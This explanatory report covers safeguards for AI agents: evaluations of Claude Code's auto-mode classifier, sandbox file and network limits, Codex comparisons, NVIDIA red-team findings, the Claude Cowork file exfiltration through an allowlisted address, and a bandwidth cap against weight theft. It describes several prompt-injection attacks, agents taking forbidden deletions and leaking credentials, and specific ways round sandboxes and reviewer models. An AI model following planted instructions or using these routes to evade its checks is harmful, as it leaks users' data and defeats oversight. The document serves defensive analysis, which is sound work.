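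Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then retested with attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure slightly overstates the classifier's performance because it includes the attacks that Anthropic had used to improve it, but the result on unseen attacks shows that the improvement extended beyond them. Anthropic gives no matching figure for harmless actions, so it is unclear whether the improved classifier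 blocks more of them.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to evaluate how well agents resist prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios with text planted to make an agent leak data, commit fraud or steal credentials, and ran each 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Trajectory Labs also tested OpenAI's Codex with its automatic checker, Auto-review (a separate product from Cursor's Auto-review). In that setup, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

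The comparison is weaker evidence about the two checkers than it seems, because the difference between the products came mostly from the models. With all checks off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access, and Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of those. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared. Both agents also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in either company's own browser tools.

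Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The true rate could be higher still, because ten runs of the same scenario are not independent. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the test, which a persistent attacker would do.

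### Requests that leave the limits open

The least favourable results come from ordinary requests with no attacker involved. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 operations tasks. The agent had to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they might cover and how much was at stake. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in an environment that also contained other people's similar jobs.

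The agent took 253 actions that changed something. According to the researchers' answer key, 142 of them affected something outside the permitted set, and auto mode allowed 115 of those, or 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions. Auto mode only slightly increased the share of the tasks that the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with checks off to 32.8%.

About 11 percentage points of the 64-point gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% come from actions that never reached the classifier. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode exempts, and 51 of those edits were outside the permitted set. The classifier judged the other 160 actions and missed 64 of the 91 that were outside the permitted set, or 70.3%.

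The choice of tasks explains more of the difference between the two rates. Anthropic's 52 actions were accidents from everyday work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Ji and colleagues write that the rates are not directly comparable. Labelling errors are an unlikely explanation. A Claude model used the answer key to label the actions, and a person agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Reversing the other six labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

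The answer key includes rules that the requests do not state. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The three agents attempted 143 forbidden actions, and 132 of them broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier tool calls. For example, one request asked for the deletion of old files from a range of tickets without saying whose, but the key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own.

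The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Forbidden actions missed, original request | Missed with limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Blocked with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

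Both kinds of error fell, which a stricter or more lenient setting could not have achieved. Under the original requests, none of the checkers blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones, because they lacked the information to distinguish the two.

This does not entirely excuse the classifier's performance. Anthropic's instructions treat whatever the user has not authorised as unauthorised, so a vague request to delete files should not cover a colleague's, and deleting them does the same harm whether or not the user stated the limit. But the 81% mostly measures how well auto mode infers limits nobody stated, and users can largely fix the problem by stating them. When Yang and colleagues reran the complete tasks with the limits included, none of the agents attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

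That result looks better than the one from Dong and colleagues, who found that stricter instructions did not restrain Claude models. But most of their prompts included a memo urging disclosure, and the agents here faced no such pressure. The added limits also came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas a hurried user might leave some out or get them wrong.

In the November tasks, Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions, or 54%, compared with 70.3% in April. With so few actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 72%, so the classifier may not have improved at all. When the researchers substituted a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, misses on the 24 actions fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model declined to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. False alarms on a separate set of 224 harmless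 actions rose from 23 to 134.

The tests also found that checkers can miss more forbidden actions when tool results are hidden from them, as they are from Claude Code's classifier. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the job owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. In a common test procedure with the limits stated, checkers missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations without that output and 4% with it. Anthropic accepts this limitation because hiding tool results protects the classifier from instructions planted in them. Yang and colleagues did not test whether showing the classifier tool results would make it easier to attack.

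Codex's Auto-review already receives shortened tool results and can look things up for itself. It rates each action for authorisation and for risk. In one run, it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but allowed 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. Better information would not have prevented these remaining errors, because Auto-review had already rated the actions low for authorisation.

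### Willison's objection

When auto mode appeared, the programmer Simon Willison objected to the whole approach in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). He wrote that protections against prompt injection that rely on AI are "non-deterministic by nature", and he wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox that limits files and network connections by fixed rules. The November tests illustrate his point, since Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

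Cat Wu of Anthropic replied by comparing auto mode with people, telling Willison at a conference in July that for prompt injection and exfiltration "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer." The experiment with 1,053 testers supports the comparison, at least for obvious dangers. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. He also noted that it allowed 11% of dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection.

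The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests, because a classifier can review actions better than the average user and still be a poor substitute for a fixed limit. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that when a researcher described a successful attack, Anthropic answered that auto mode is a best-effort classifier and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation with network limits. Anthropic's documentation also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and says users can combine it with a sandbox.

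A sandbox would not have been enough for the operations tasks, though. The agent had a legitimate reason to connect to the system that held the jobs and files, and a rule that allows the connection does not distinguish the user's files from a colleague's. Making that distinction requires either checking each action against explicit limits or using an account that can delete only what its owner created.

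## Claude Code's sandbox and its file and network limits

Anthropic told a researcher that auto mode was not its security boundary and pointed instead to operating-system isolation with network limits. Claude Code has offered such a sandbox since October 2025, but it applies only to shell commands and users have to switch it on. How much it would stop depends on a few settings, and the defaults leave almost every file on the computer readable.

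### How the operating system enforces the limits

Claude Code restricts file access with Seatbelt, a sandboxing framework built into macOS, or, on Linux, with bubblewrap, an open-source tool that starts a program with a restricted view of the machine. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can't write to a few protected files inside the project folder, including Claude Code's own settings. A command that could edit those files could grant itself new permissions, or add a program for Claude Code to run outside the sandbox later.

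One command often starts several programs. A request to run a site's tests may start a script, which starts an installer, which runs code that the user has never seen. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January 2026, explains that a check in the harness is not enough because the harness can inspect a tool call before it runs, but not what the resulting programs do. The operating system attaches the sandbox's limits to the first process, and every process started from it inherits them, so the installer has no more access than the original command.

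The sandbox blocks a command's direct access to the network, so the command must connect through a proxy, a program that runs on the user's machine outside the sandbox. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network namespace with no connection to the machine's real network. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy makes connections on the command's behalf and checks each hostname against lists of allowed and denied destinations. The allowed list starts empty.

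Claude Code points programs to the proxy through environment variables, which are settings a program can read when it starts. Some programs, including most database clients, ignore these variables and fail to connect even to an allowed host, which is inconvenient but safe. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, describes an early prototype at OpenAI that relied only on such variables. He calls its network protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. His team replaced it with a separate Windows account for the agent's commands, which the firewall blocks from the network. Setting up that account requires administrator rights, which the team had hoped to avoid.

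Claude Code's proxy relies on the hostname that a program supplies, and by default it does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox might use this to reach unapproved hosts. It recommends that anyone who needs a stronger guarantee use a proxy that inspects traffic. Data can also leave through an approved host, as happened with Claude Cowork.

### What the agent receives after a refusal

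If a command tries to change a protected file, it fails with an ordinary error, such as a message that the file system is read-only. If the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude Code names the refused host in the command's result. With manual approvals, the user usually gets a prompt the first time a command needs a new host. In auto mode, the agent lists the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. The classifier's approval covers those hosts for that command only.

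If a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may also ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. With manual approvals, the user sees a prompt labeling the command as unsandboxed. In auto mode, the classifier decides, and with permission checks bypassed, the command runs. A rule that allows the command also approves the retry without a prompt, so a user who once allowed a download tool may have allowed it outside the sandbox too.

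Some commands have to be retried outside the sandbox because some legitimate tools don't work inside it. But the decision to allow a retry falls to the same people and classifiers whose mistakes the sandbox was meant to make less important. Anthropic provides a strict mode that turns these retries off.

### Why each limit fails without the other

Restricting where an agent can write stops a prompt injection from making it damage the system's files. If the network is left open, though, the injection can still make the agent read a private key that signs the user in to other machines and send it to an attacker. Restricting reads would protect the key, but the agent has to read the project it is working on and could still send those files.

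If the administrator restricts the network but leaves the files open, the agent can't send the key directly. It can still change a file that another program later executes, such as the list of commands a terminal runs when it opens. Those commands run outside the sandbox, with the user's full network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the post that introduced the sandbox, concludes that effective sandboxing requires both file and network limits.

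Claude Code lets users turn off the file limits while keeping the network limits. Only the user or an administrator can do this, so a downloaded project cannot turn off the file limits through its own settings.

### Which tools the sandbox covers

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the other things Claude Code can run, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* and the main documentation.

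| What runs | What restricts it |
|---|---|
| Shell commands requested by the agent, and every program they start | The sandbox, when it is on |
| Built-in tools for reading, editing and writing files | Permission rules only |
| Built-in tools for fetching web pages and searching the web | Permission rules only |
| Local MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools) and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) | Nothing in the sandbox; they run with the user's full access |
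| Control of the screen and desktop applications | A permission prompt for each application |
| Commands that the user types directly | Usually nothing beyond the user's own access |

Subagents use the same sandbox settings as the session that started them.

A shell command runs outside the sandbox if the user or the classifier approves a retry, or if it matches a list of excluded commands. By default, Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox when the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required package is missing, but a setting makes it refuse to start instead. On Windows there is no sandbox unless the user runs Claude Code inside Microsoft's Linux environment.

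By default, a sandboxed command can read the whole computer except for a few denied folders, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to deny. On the web server, a command could therefore read the customer records if the account running Claude Code can. If the administrator denies the records folder in the sandbox settings, commands can't open it, but the built-in file-reading tool still can. A permission rule against reading the folder is better, because it applies to the file-reading tool and Claude Code also adds it to the sandbox. Running Claude Code under an account that has no access to the records would be best, because that limit would cover every row of the table.

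Because of these gaps, Anthropic does not consider the shell sandbox sufficient for fully unattended work. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a standalone version of the same sandbox, a container or a virtual machine, so that the file tools, MCP servers and hooks are also contained. A virtual machine gives the strongest separation but takes the most effort to set up.

### Fewer prompts

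In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. Most of the reduction comes from a mode that automatically approves any command that runs inside the sandbox. Fewer prompts should help with approval fatigue, since the ones that remain are more likely to concern something unusual.

The 84% figure measures convenience, though. Anthropic published no count of harmful actions that the sandbox stopped, or of harmless commands that failed inside it. The second number matters because users respond to failures by making exceptions. The documentation lists several common tools that need exceptions, including Docker, which runs programs in containers. An excluded command runs with the user's full access, and Anthropic warns that some exclusions are broader than they look. If an excluded program runs files from the project folder, the agent can write those files and so run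 its own code outside the sandbox.

### The credentials sent out in 24 of 25 runs

In February 2026, during a controlled exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt looked like routine task instructions, but one set-up step told Claude Code to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts with it.

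All the runs used the same prompt, so the figure shows that this prompt worked reliably. It does not measure how often such prompts succeed in general, or what share of employees would fall for the email.

Anthropic's model-based defences compare what an agent does with what its user wants. In the exercise, the employee had pasted in the instruction, so these defences had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

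Auto mode came out the following month. It now has a hard denial for sending out sensitive data, so it might do better, but only if the classifier recognises the credentials and the destination.

Fixed limits would have stopped the upload regardless of who asked for it. If the network limit blocks every unlisted destination, the upload fails. If the file limit covers the credentials, the agent can't read them in the first place. Anthropic says these two limits are the only defence that holds in such a case.

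Claude Code's own sandbox would not necessarily have supplied them, however. Under the current defaults, the sandbox is off, and credential files remain readable when it is switched on. Because the upload would go to a new host, Claude Code with manual approvals would then ask the employee whether to allow it. An employee who believed the task came from a colleague might well say yes. To get a refusal that doesn't depend on the employee, the company has to deny access to the credentials or select the strict allowlist, which blocks unlisted hosts without asking, and it also has to turn off retries outside the sandbox.

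Claude Code can also hide a credential while still letting commands use it. On Linux, a sandboxed command receives a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value in requests to hosts the user has chosen. The placeholder is useless to anyone who steals it. Hiding the credential this way requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic, and it does not limit what the credential allows. A hidden token with PocketOS's permissions could still have deleted the database if Railway's API was one of the chosen hosts.

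### Flaws in the code that ran before consent

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in what Claude Code did before asking. In the most direct case, a developer copied someone else's project to review it, and the project included a settings file that defined a hook. Claude Code read the file during startup and ran the hook before the developer had agreed to trust the folder.

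The sandbox could not have contained that hook, because hooks run outside it. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts a folder before it reads or runs the project's settings. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's machine.

Anthropic's broader lesson from its incidents is to be wary of custom components. The standard parts it used, such as virtual machine software and system call filters, held up in every product, and the flaws were in what Anthropic had built around them. This is plausible because attackers have spent years trying to break the standard parts, while the custom ones are new.

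Later changes to the sandbox also addressed gaps in the code that sets which limits the system applies, not flaws in Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Until a recent release, a setting in a project's files could re-enable retries outside the sandbox after the user had turned them off. The proxy used to connect to any address an allowed hostname resolved to, including services on the user's own machine, but it now refuses most such local addresses.

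NVIDIA points out that Seatbelt and bubblewrap share the kernel of the machine they protect, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape the sandbox and take over the computer. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine with its own kernel.

### How Codex differs

OpenAI's Codex uses much the same system features as Claude Code, with different defaults. Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode (OpenAI's *Sandbox*), and commands start with no network access (OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*).

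| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | Off | On |
| Files that commands can change | Project folder, temporary folder and added folders | Project folder, temporary folders and added folders |
| Files that commands can read | Almost all | Almost all |
| Network | Closed; the user or classifier can open it host by host | Closed; once opened, unrestricted unless the user also turns on a proxy |
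| If the system cannot enforce the limits | Commands run without a sandbox, unless a setting forbids it | Codex refuses to run the command |
| Windows without Linux | No sandbox | OpenAI's own sandbox |

Codex is safer for someone who installs it and changes nothing. The comparison is less clear once a task needs the internet. A Claude Code user with the sandbox on can allow one host, while a Codex user who turns on network access for all commands allows every destination unless they also turn on a proxy that restricts traffic by domain. The proxy is off by default and does not open the network by itself, so the user has to change both settings to get an allowlist.

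Codex's sandbox has similar gaps in coverage. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, the limits on local commands do not apply to MCP servers, connections to outside applications, or the agent's use of a browser, all of which have separate controls. Commands approved to run outside the sandbox are also exempt, as in Claude Code.

The cloud version of Codex separates the part of a job that needs secrets from the part the agent controls. A setup phase can use the network and any stored secrets to install software. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, so an agent tricked into looking for them would find none. The agent then works offline unless the user enables internet access.

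OpenAI (2026) adds restrictions for its own staff beyond the product's defaults. Employees cannot select the mode that runs without a sandbox. A centrally managed network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The company does let some common commands, such as those that only inspect its computing clusters, run outside the sandbox without approval.

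With the sandbox on, both products come close to providing the three controls that NVIDIA considers mandatory: limits on outgoing connections, writing outside the project and changing the agent's configuration. By default, both let the agent read files outside the project, which NVIDIA recommends blocking but does not consider mandatory to block. The February exercise is a good argument for making that control mandatory. Claude Code also offers to remember an approved host for future sessions. NVIDIA objects to remembered approvals because one legitimate approval can enable later abuse.

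### Four failures that NVIDIA kept finding

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, spent six months testing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes four failures that recurred regardless of the software the agents used.

- Agents had no access control of their own. Several held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network.
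- Agents had tools that could run arbitrary code. The testers could often get a harmful program to run by asking for an ordinary step, such as installing a software package.
- Nothing restricted outgoing connections, so the testers could send data out or connect directly to the machine that the agent ran on.
- Agents could read secrets in plain text, in places such as settings files, command histories and environment variables.

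NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or any success rates, so the findings can't show how common each failure is. Most of the agents were assistants that people reach through chat, which are more exposed to strangers than a coding agent on one developer's laptop. NVIDIA also recommends its own sandbox product, OpenShell, alongside Docker and virtual machines. Still, the testers described what had obstructed them, which is useful evidence about which restrictions work.

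Access control made agents much harder to test, and it is NVIDIA's first recommendation. It would not have helped in Anthropic's exercise, where the person running the prompt was an authorised user. Instructions to the model and reviews by a second model hindered the testers least. The testers got past them by posing as administrators, moving towards a harmful request in small steps, or hiding the harmful part inside routine work.

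Strict limits on outgoing connections slowed the testers down because they had to do everything through the agent, which sometimes began refusing requests and had to be restarted. But the limits did not protect secrets that the agent could read. In some tests, the agent could not send credentials over the network, so the testers persuaded it to type them in the chat.

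## Claude Cowork and the files sent out through an approved address

The strict network limits that slowed NVIDIA's testers still let an agent connect to approved addresses, through which data can leave. Security researchers demonstrated this in January 2026 with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork's file and network limits were both on and worked as Anthropic had designed them.

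### One folder inside a virtual machine

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* reports that software development makes up less than 10% of Cowork's use, and that business operations and content creation are the largest categories.

The first version ran each task in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own Linux kernel and files. Cowork mounted a workspace folder that the user chose, and nothing else on the computer was visible inside the virtual machine except a folder of Claude's settings. The user's credentials stayed in the computer's keychain, a protected store for passwords and keys. The virtual machine held only a token for the current session, with reduced permissions, and revoking it didn't affect the user's own login. A proxy checked outgoing connections against an allowlist.

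This file limit is much tighter than the one in Claude Code's sandbox, where commands can read almost the whole computer by default. If a planted instruction took over the agent, the agent could damage the workspace but could not open a tax return in a folder next to the workspace.

How much damage the agent can do inside the workspace depends on the mount mode. In a read-only folder, it can read files but not change them. In a read-write folder, it can also edit and delete them. A third mode allows editing but not deletion, which suits records that the agent has to keep up to date, although it can presumably still overwrite their contents. No mode prevents a leak, because the agent can read the files in all three.

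Cowork must also handle links, which are entries in one folder that point to a file in another. Anthropic warns that the software must work out where a link leads before it checks the location, or a link in the workspace could open a file outside it. Administrators can limit which folders employees may attach. Until they do, employees using the version for companies that run Claude through a third party can attach any folder they can open, according to Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*.

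### Why Cowork relies on fixed limits

Claude Code could launch with approval prompts because its typical user was a developer, who can usually tell what a command will do. Anthropic did not expect an office worker to judge a shell command that finds and deletes temporary files. It concluded that when users lack the expertise to approve exceptions, administrators should set a boundary that is always on and allows no exceptions. The experiment in which professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands suggests that expertise protects people less than this reasoning assumes. If so, the argument for fixed limits applies to developers too.

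In Cowork's original design, the agent ran entirely inside the virtual machine, and no outside program could authorize a command to run outside the virtual machine. Claude Code, by contrast, can rerun a command outside its sandbox if the user or the classifier approves.

Cowork does need the user's explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file. In companies, employees by default approve, task by task, the changes it makes through a connector (a link to an outside service such as email), according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Someone who can't read a shell command can still say whether she wants a file deleted or an email sent. The virtual machine would not stop an unwanted email, because it does not limit what the agent does through access the user has granted.

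### What changed when the agent moved out

When Cowork ran entirely inside the virtual machine, the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, and the agent could not help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop, the cycle of model requests and tool calls, onto the user's computer and left code execution inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails now, Cowork can still answer questions, read files and fetch web pages, but it can't run commands. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer.

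Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts any code the agent runs. This reasoning doesn't cover the file tools, which also moved. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Cowork's local version reads and writes files directly on the computer, and a permission system in the application limits it to the connected folders. In the original design, the machine where the agent worked didn't contain the other folders. The file tools now run on the same computer as those folders, so blocking access to them depends on Anthropic's custom code, which the company trusts less than standard parts.

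In July 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that researchers had used Cowork to reach files outside its workspace on a Mac, and that Anthropic had partially mitigated the problem.

On 6 October, Anthropic moved all new tasks on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans to its own servers. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic explained that users disliked the virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery life and speed, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops (quoted in Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*). When a cloud task needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop application copies only that file from a connected folder. Users on these plans cannot switch back. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* directs anyone who wants to run new tasks on their own computer to Claude Code, which is a poor fit for people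 who chose Cowork because they don't read code.

### The January leak

The security company PromptArmor documented the leak two days after Cowork's release, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. The weakness predated Cowork and came from the environment in which Claude runs code. The allowlist was supposed to prevent this kind of theft, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

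According to Anthropic, the workspace contained a malicious file with hidden instructions and an access key to an outsider's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage with the outsider's key. The proxy checked the destination, found Anthropic's address on the allowlist and let the upload through, so the files reached the outsider's account. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that the user did not have to approve anything further.

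Anthropic could not have prevented this by removing the address from the approved list, because Cowork uses that address to reach the model. Keeping the user's credentials outside the virtual machine did not help either, because the key the agent needed came in with the file.

Anthropic writes that model-based defences could not have helped, because they had nothing unusual to catch. This is convincing for the February exercise, in which an employee had pasted in the instruction to send credentials, but less so here, because the user had not asked for an upload. A classifier like the one in auto mode, which Anthropic released two months later, might have blocked the upload, although it misses some exfiltration attempts.

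### An approved address permits everything behind it

The proxy checked only each request's destination, but a service at one address can offer many operations to many customers. Anthropic's address handles both requests for a model's reply and file uploads, for anyone with an account. When Cowork's allowlist permitted the address, it permitted all of those operations in every account.

Suppose a service offers 20 operations and has 10,000 customers. A rule that lets an agent reach the service's address permits 200,000 combinations of operation and account, but an agent that needs two operations in its owner's account needs only 2 of them.

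Anthropic now suggests thinking of the allowlist as a "capability grant", because adding an address gives the agent every function available there. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. To give the agent only what it needs, a rule has to check whose account a request uses and which operation it performs, as well as its destination. The January upload went to a permitted destination, but a check on the account would have blocked it because the key belonged to a stranger. A check on the operation would also have blocked it if the task involved no uploads.

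Checking the account and the operation takes more work than keeping a list of approved addresses. Both are inside the encrypted request, so a proxy has to decrypt the traffic to read them, which Claude Code's proxy does not do by default. Someone also has to write rules for each service and update them when the service changes. Anthropic can do this for its own API, but an administrator who allows a hundred outside services would probably do it only for the most important ones. Even with these checks, a permitted request could carry too much data or data from the wrong source. Other designs address this by capping the volume or attaching rules to the data itself.

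### The repair

Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine and rejects any other key, even a valid one. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material themselves. The fix therefore mainly checks which account a request uses. If a planted instruction led the agent to upload files with the session's own token, the files would presumably go to the user's account, where the outsider could not collect them.

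Anthropic could not make this check on its servers because the outsider's key was genuine, and an upload from Cowork looked the same as one from any other program using that key. Refusing such uploads would have blocked ordinary customers too. Inside the virtual machine, a request's origin is known and only one token is legitimate, so any other key must have come from somewhere else.

A control inside the virtual machine is more exposed to the agent, though. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms and says the two outside the machine's kernel would keep working if the agent gained full control of the machine, but a proxy inside the machine might not. In cloud sessions, all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which code in the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass. Anthropic runs both the sandbox and the proxy in those sessions, so it can presumably still tell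 which session sent a request.

It is unclear whether the allowlist covers web fetches. Anthropic tells companies that their network settings do not apply to Cowork's web search and web fetch tools or to MCP connections, but the architecture overview says the settings do govern web fetches in local sessions. An administrator who depends on the answer would have to test it. Separately, the web fetch tool opens only search results and addresses that the user has shared.

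If the web server's allowlist includes the model provider's address and checks nothing else, it allows requests under any account at the provider. A narrower rule would require the company's own account and allow only requests for the model's replies. The company would have to enforce this rule on its own side, where it knows that the request came from the agent. The agent's account should still have no access to the customer records, because Anthropic warns that any sandbox with outgoing traffic can leak what the agent can read.

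### What security teams could no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor running programs for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor activity inside it. Cowork isolates the agent in a virtual machine, which appears to EDR software as a single process, so the software can't inspect the programs running within it.

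An earlier Anthropic help page, *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, told administrators that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of how their employees use Claude. It referred them to a separate export of event logs. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* warned that if an employee mistakenly gave the agent access to a folder of student records, the university would have no record of what the agent processed.

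In May, Anthropic acknowledged that logs exported afterwards were not the same as live monitoring. It has since expanded what companies can collect, as the help pages and its *Retrieve session transcripts* describe.

| Source | What the company receives | Cloud sessions | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported events | A live stream of tool calls, approvals and errors, once an administrator sets it up | Yes | By default, no prompts, commands or file contents |
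| Session transcripts | Prompts, replies, tool calls and text results, on request | Yes | They do not record what happened on the device |
| EDR sensor inside the virtual machine | Activity in the machine, in the company's usual monitoring console | No | In beta, on macOS and Windows only |

With the default settings described in Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, an upload like the one in January would probably appear in the event stream as a successful tool call. An administrator can add commands and file paths to the stream for sessions started from the desktop application, but then has to protect logs that may contain sensitive values.

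Transcripts have more detail, but they come from the requests that reach Anthropic's servers. If the agent runs a script, the transcript contains the command and the text it returned, but not anything else the script did on the computer. Transcripts also leave passwords and personal data unmasked, so a company that retrieves them has another set of sensitive files to protect.

Neither kind of record stops a leak or necessarily makes one easy to find. Anthropic points out that when a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call.

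The sensor inside the virtual machine comes closest to the monitoring that companies had before. Security vendors are also building connections to the product, and CrowdStrike (2026) announced one in November. But the sensor does not work in cloud sessions, which are off by default for Anthropic's Enterprise customers. A company that wants to run its own sensor alongside the agent has to keep Cowork on employees' computers and accept the battery drain and interrupted work that led Anthropic to move its other customers to the cloud.

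## Anthropic's cap on data leaving the servers that hold its models

Cowork's proxy checked only where each request was going, so files could still leave through an approved address. A cap on outgoing bandwidth limits how much data can leave per second, whatever the data is and whoever is sending it. Anthropic uses such a cap to protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which fill very large files. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model on other hardware, without Anthropic's safeguards or monitoring. The cap is meant to make copying the weights so slow that Anthropic can notice the theft and stop it.

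### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic announced the cap in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter precautions called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These guard against theft of the model's weights and misuse of the model to make weapons. The accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), describes many of the new security controls as established good practice and the bandwidth cap as more experimental. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for ASL-3, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), do not mention a cap.

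The cap was "preliminary" in 2025, and Anthropic expected to lower it over time until a thief who had broken into its systems would struggle to get the model weights out undetected. Anthropic reported that setting the cap had already made intrusions easier to detect, because its staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems.

Anthropic has since confirmed that it still uses the cap, but has published little about how well it works. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the cap first among ten notable controls and described the weights as "multi-terabyte". That month it rewrote its safety policy and dropped the detailed lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July commits the company to protections at least as robust as those of ASL-3 but allows the specifics to change.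 Anthropic could therefore replace the cap with another control of equal strength and still comply.

The cap was again on the list of controls in August, according to a security blogger's account of that month's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, and the public version does not identify which six. Neither the 2025 report nor the February list gives the permitted rate or any test results. Keeping the rate secret is reasonable, since a thief could use it to plan, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the cap is now as low as Anthropic hoped.

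### Size, rate and time

The time needed to copy a model off the servers is the model's size divided by the rate at which data can leave. The sizes and rates below are illustrative and are not Anthropic's.

| What leaves | Size | At 100 MB per second | At 1 MB per second | At 0.01 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| Customer table | 50 MB | Half a second | 50 seconds | 83 minutes |
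| Password | 20 bytes | Instant | Instant | Instant |

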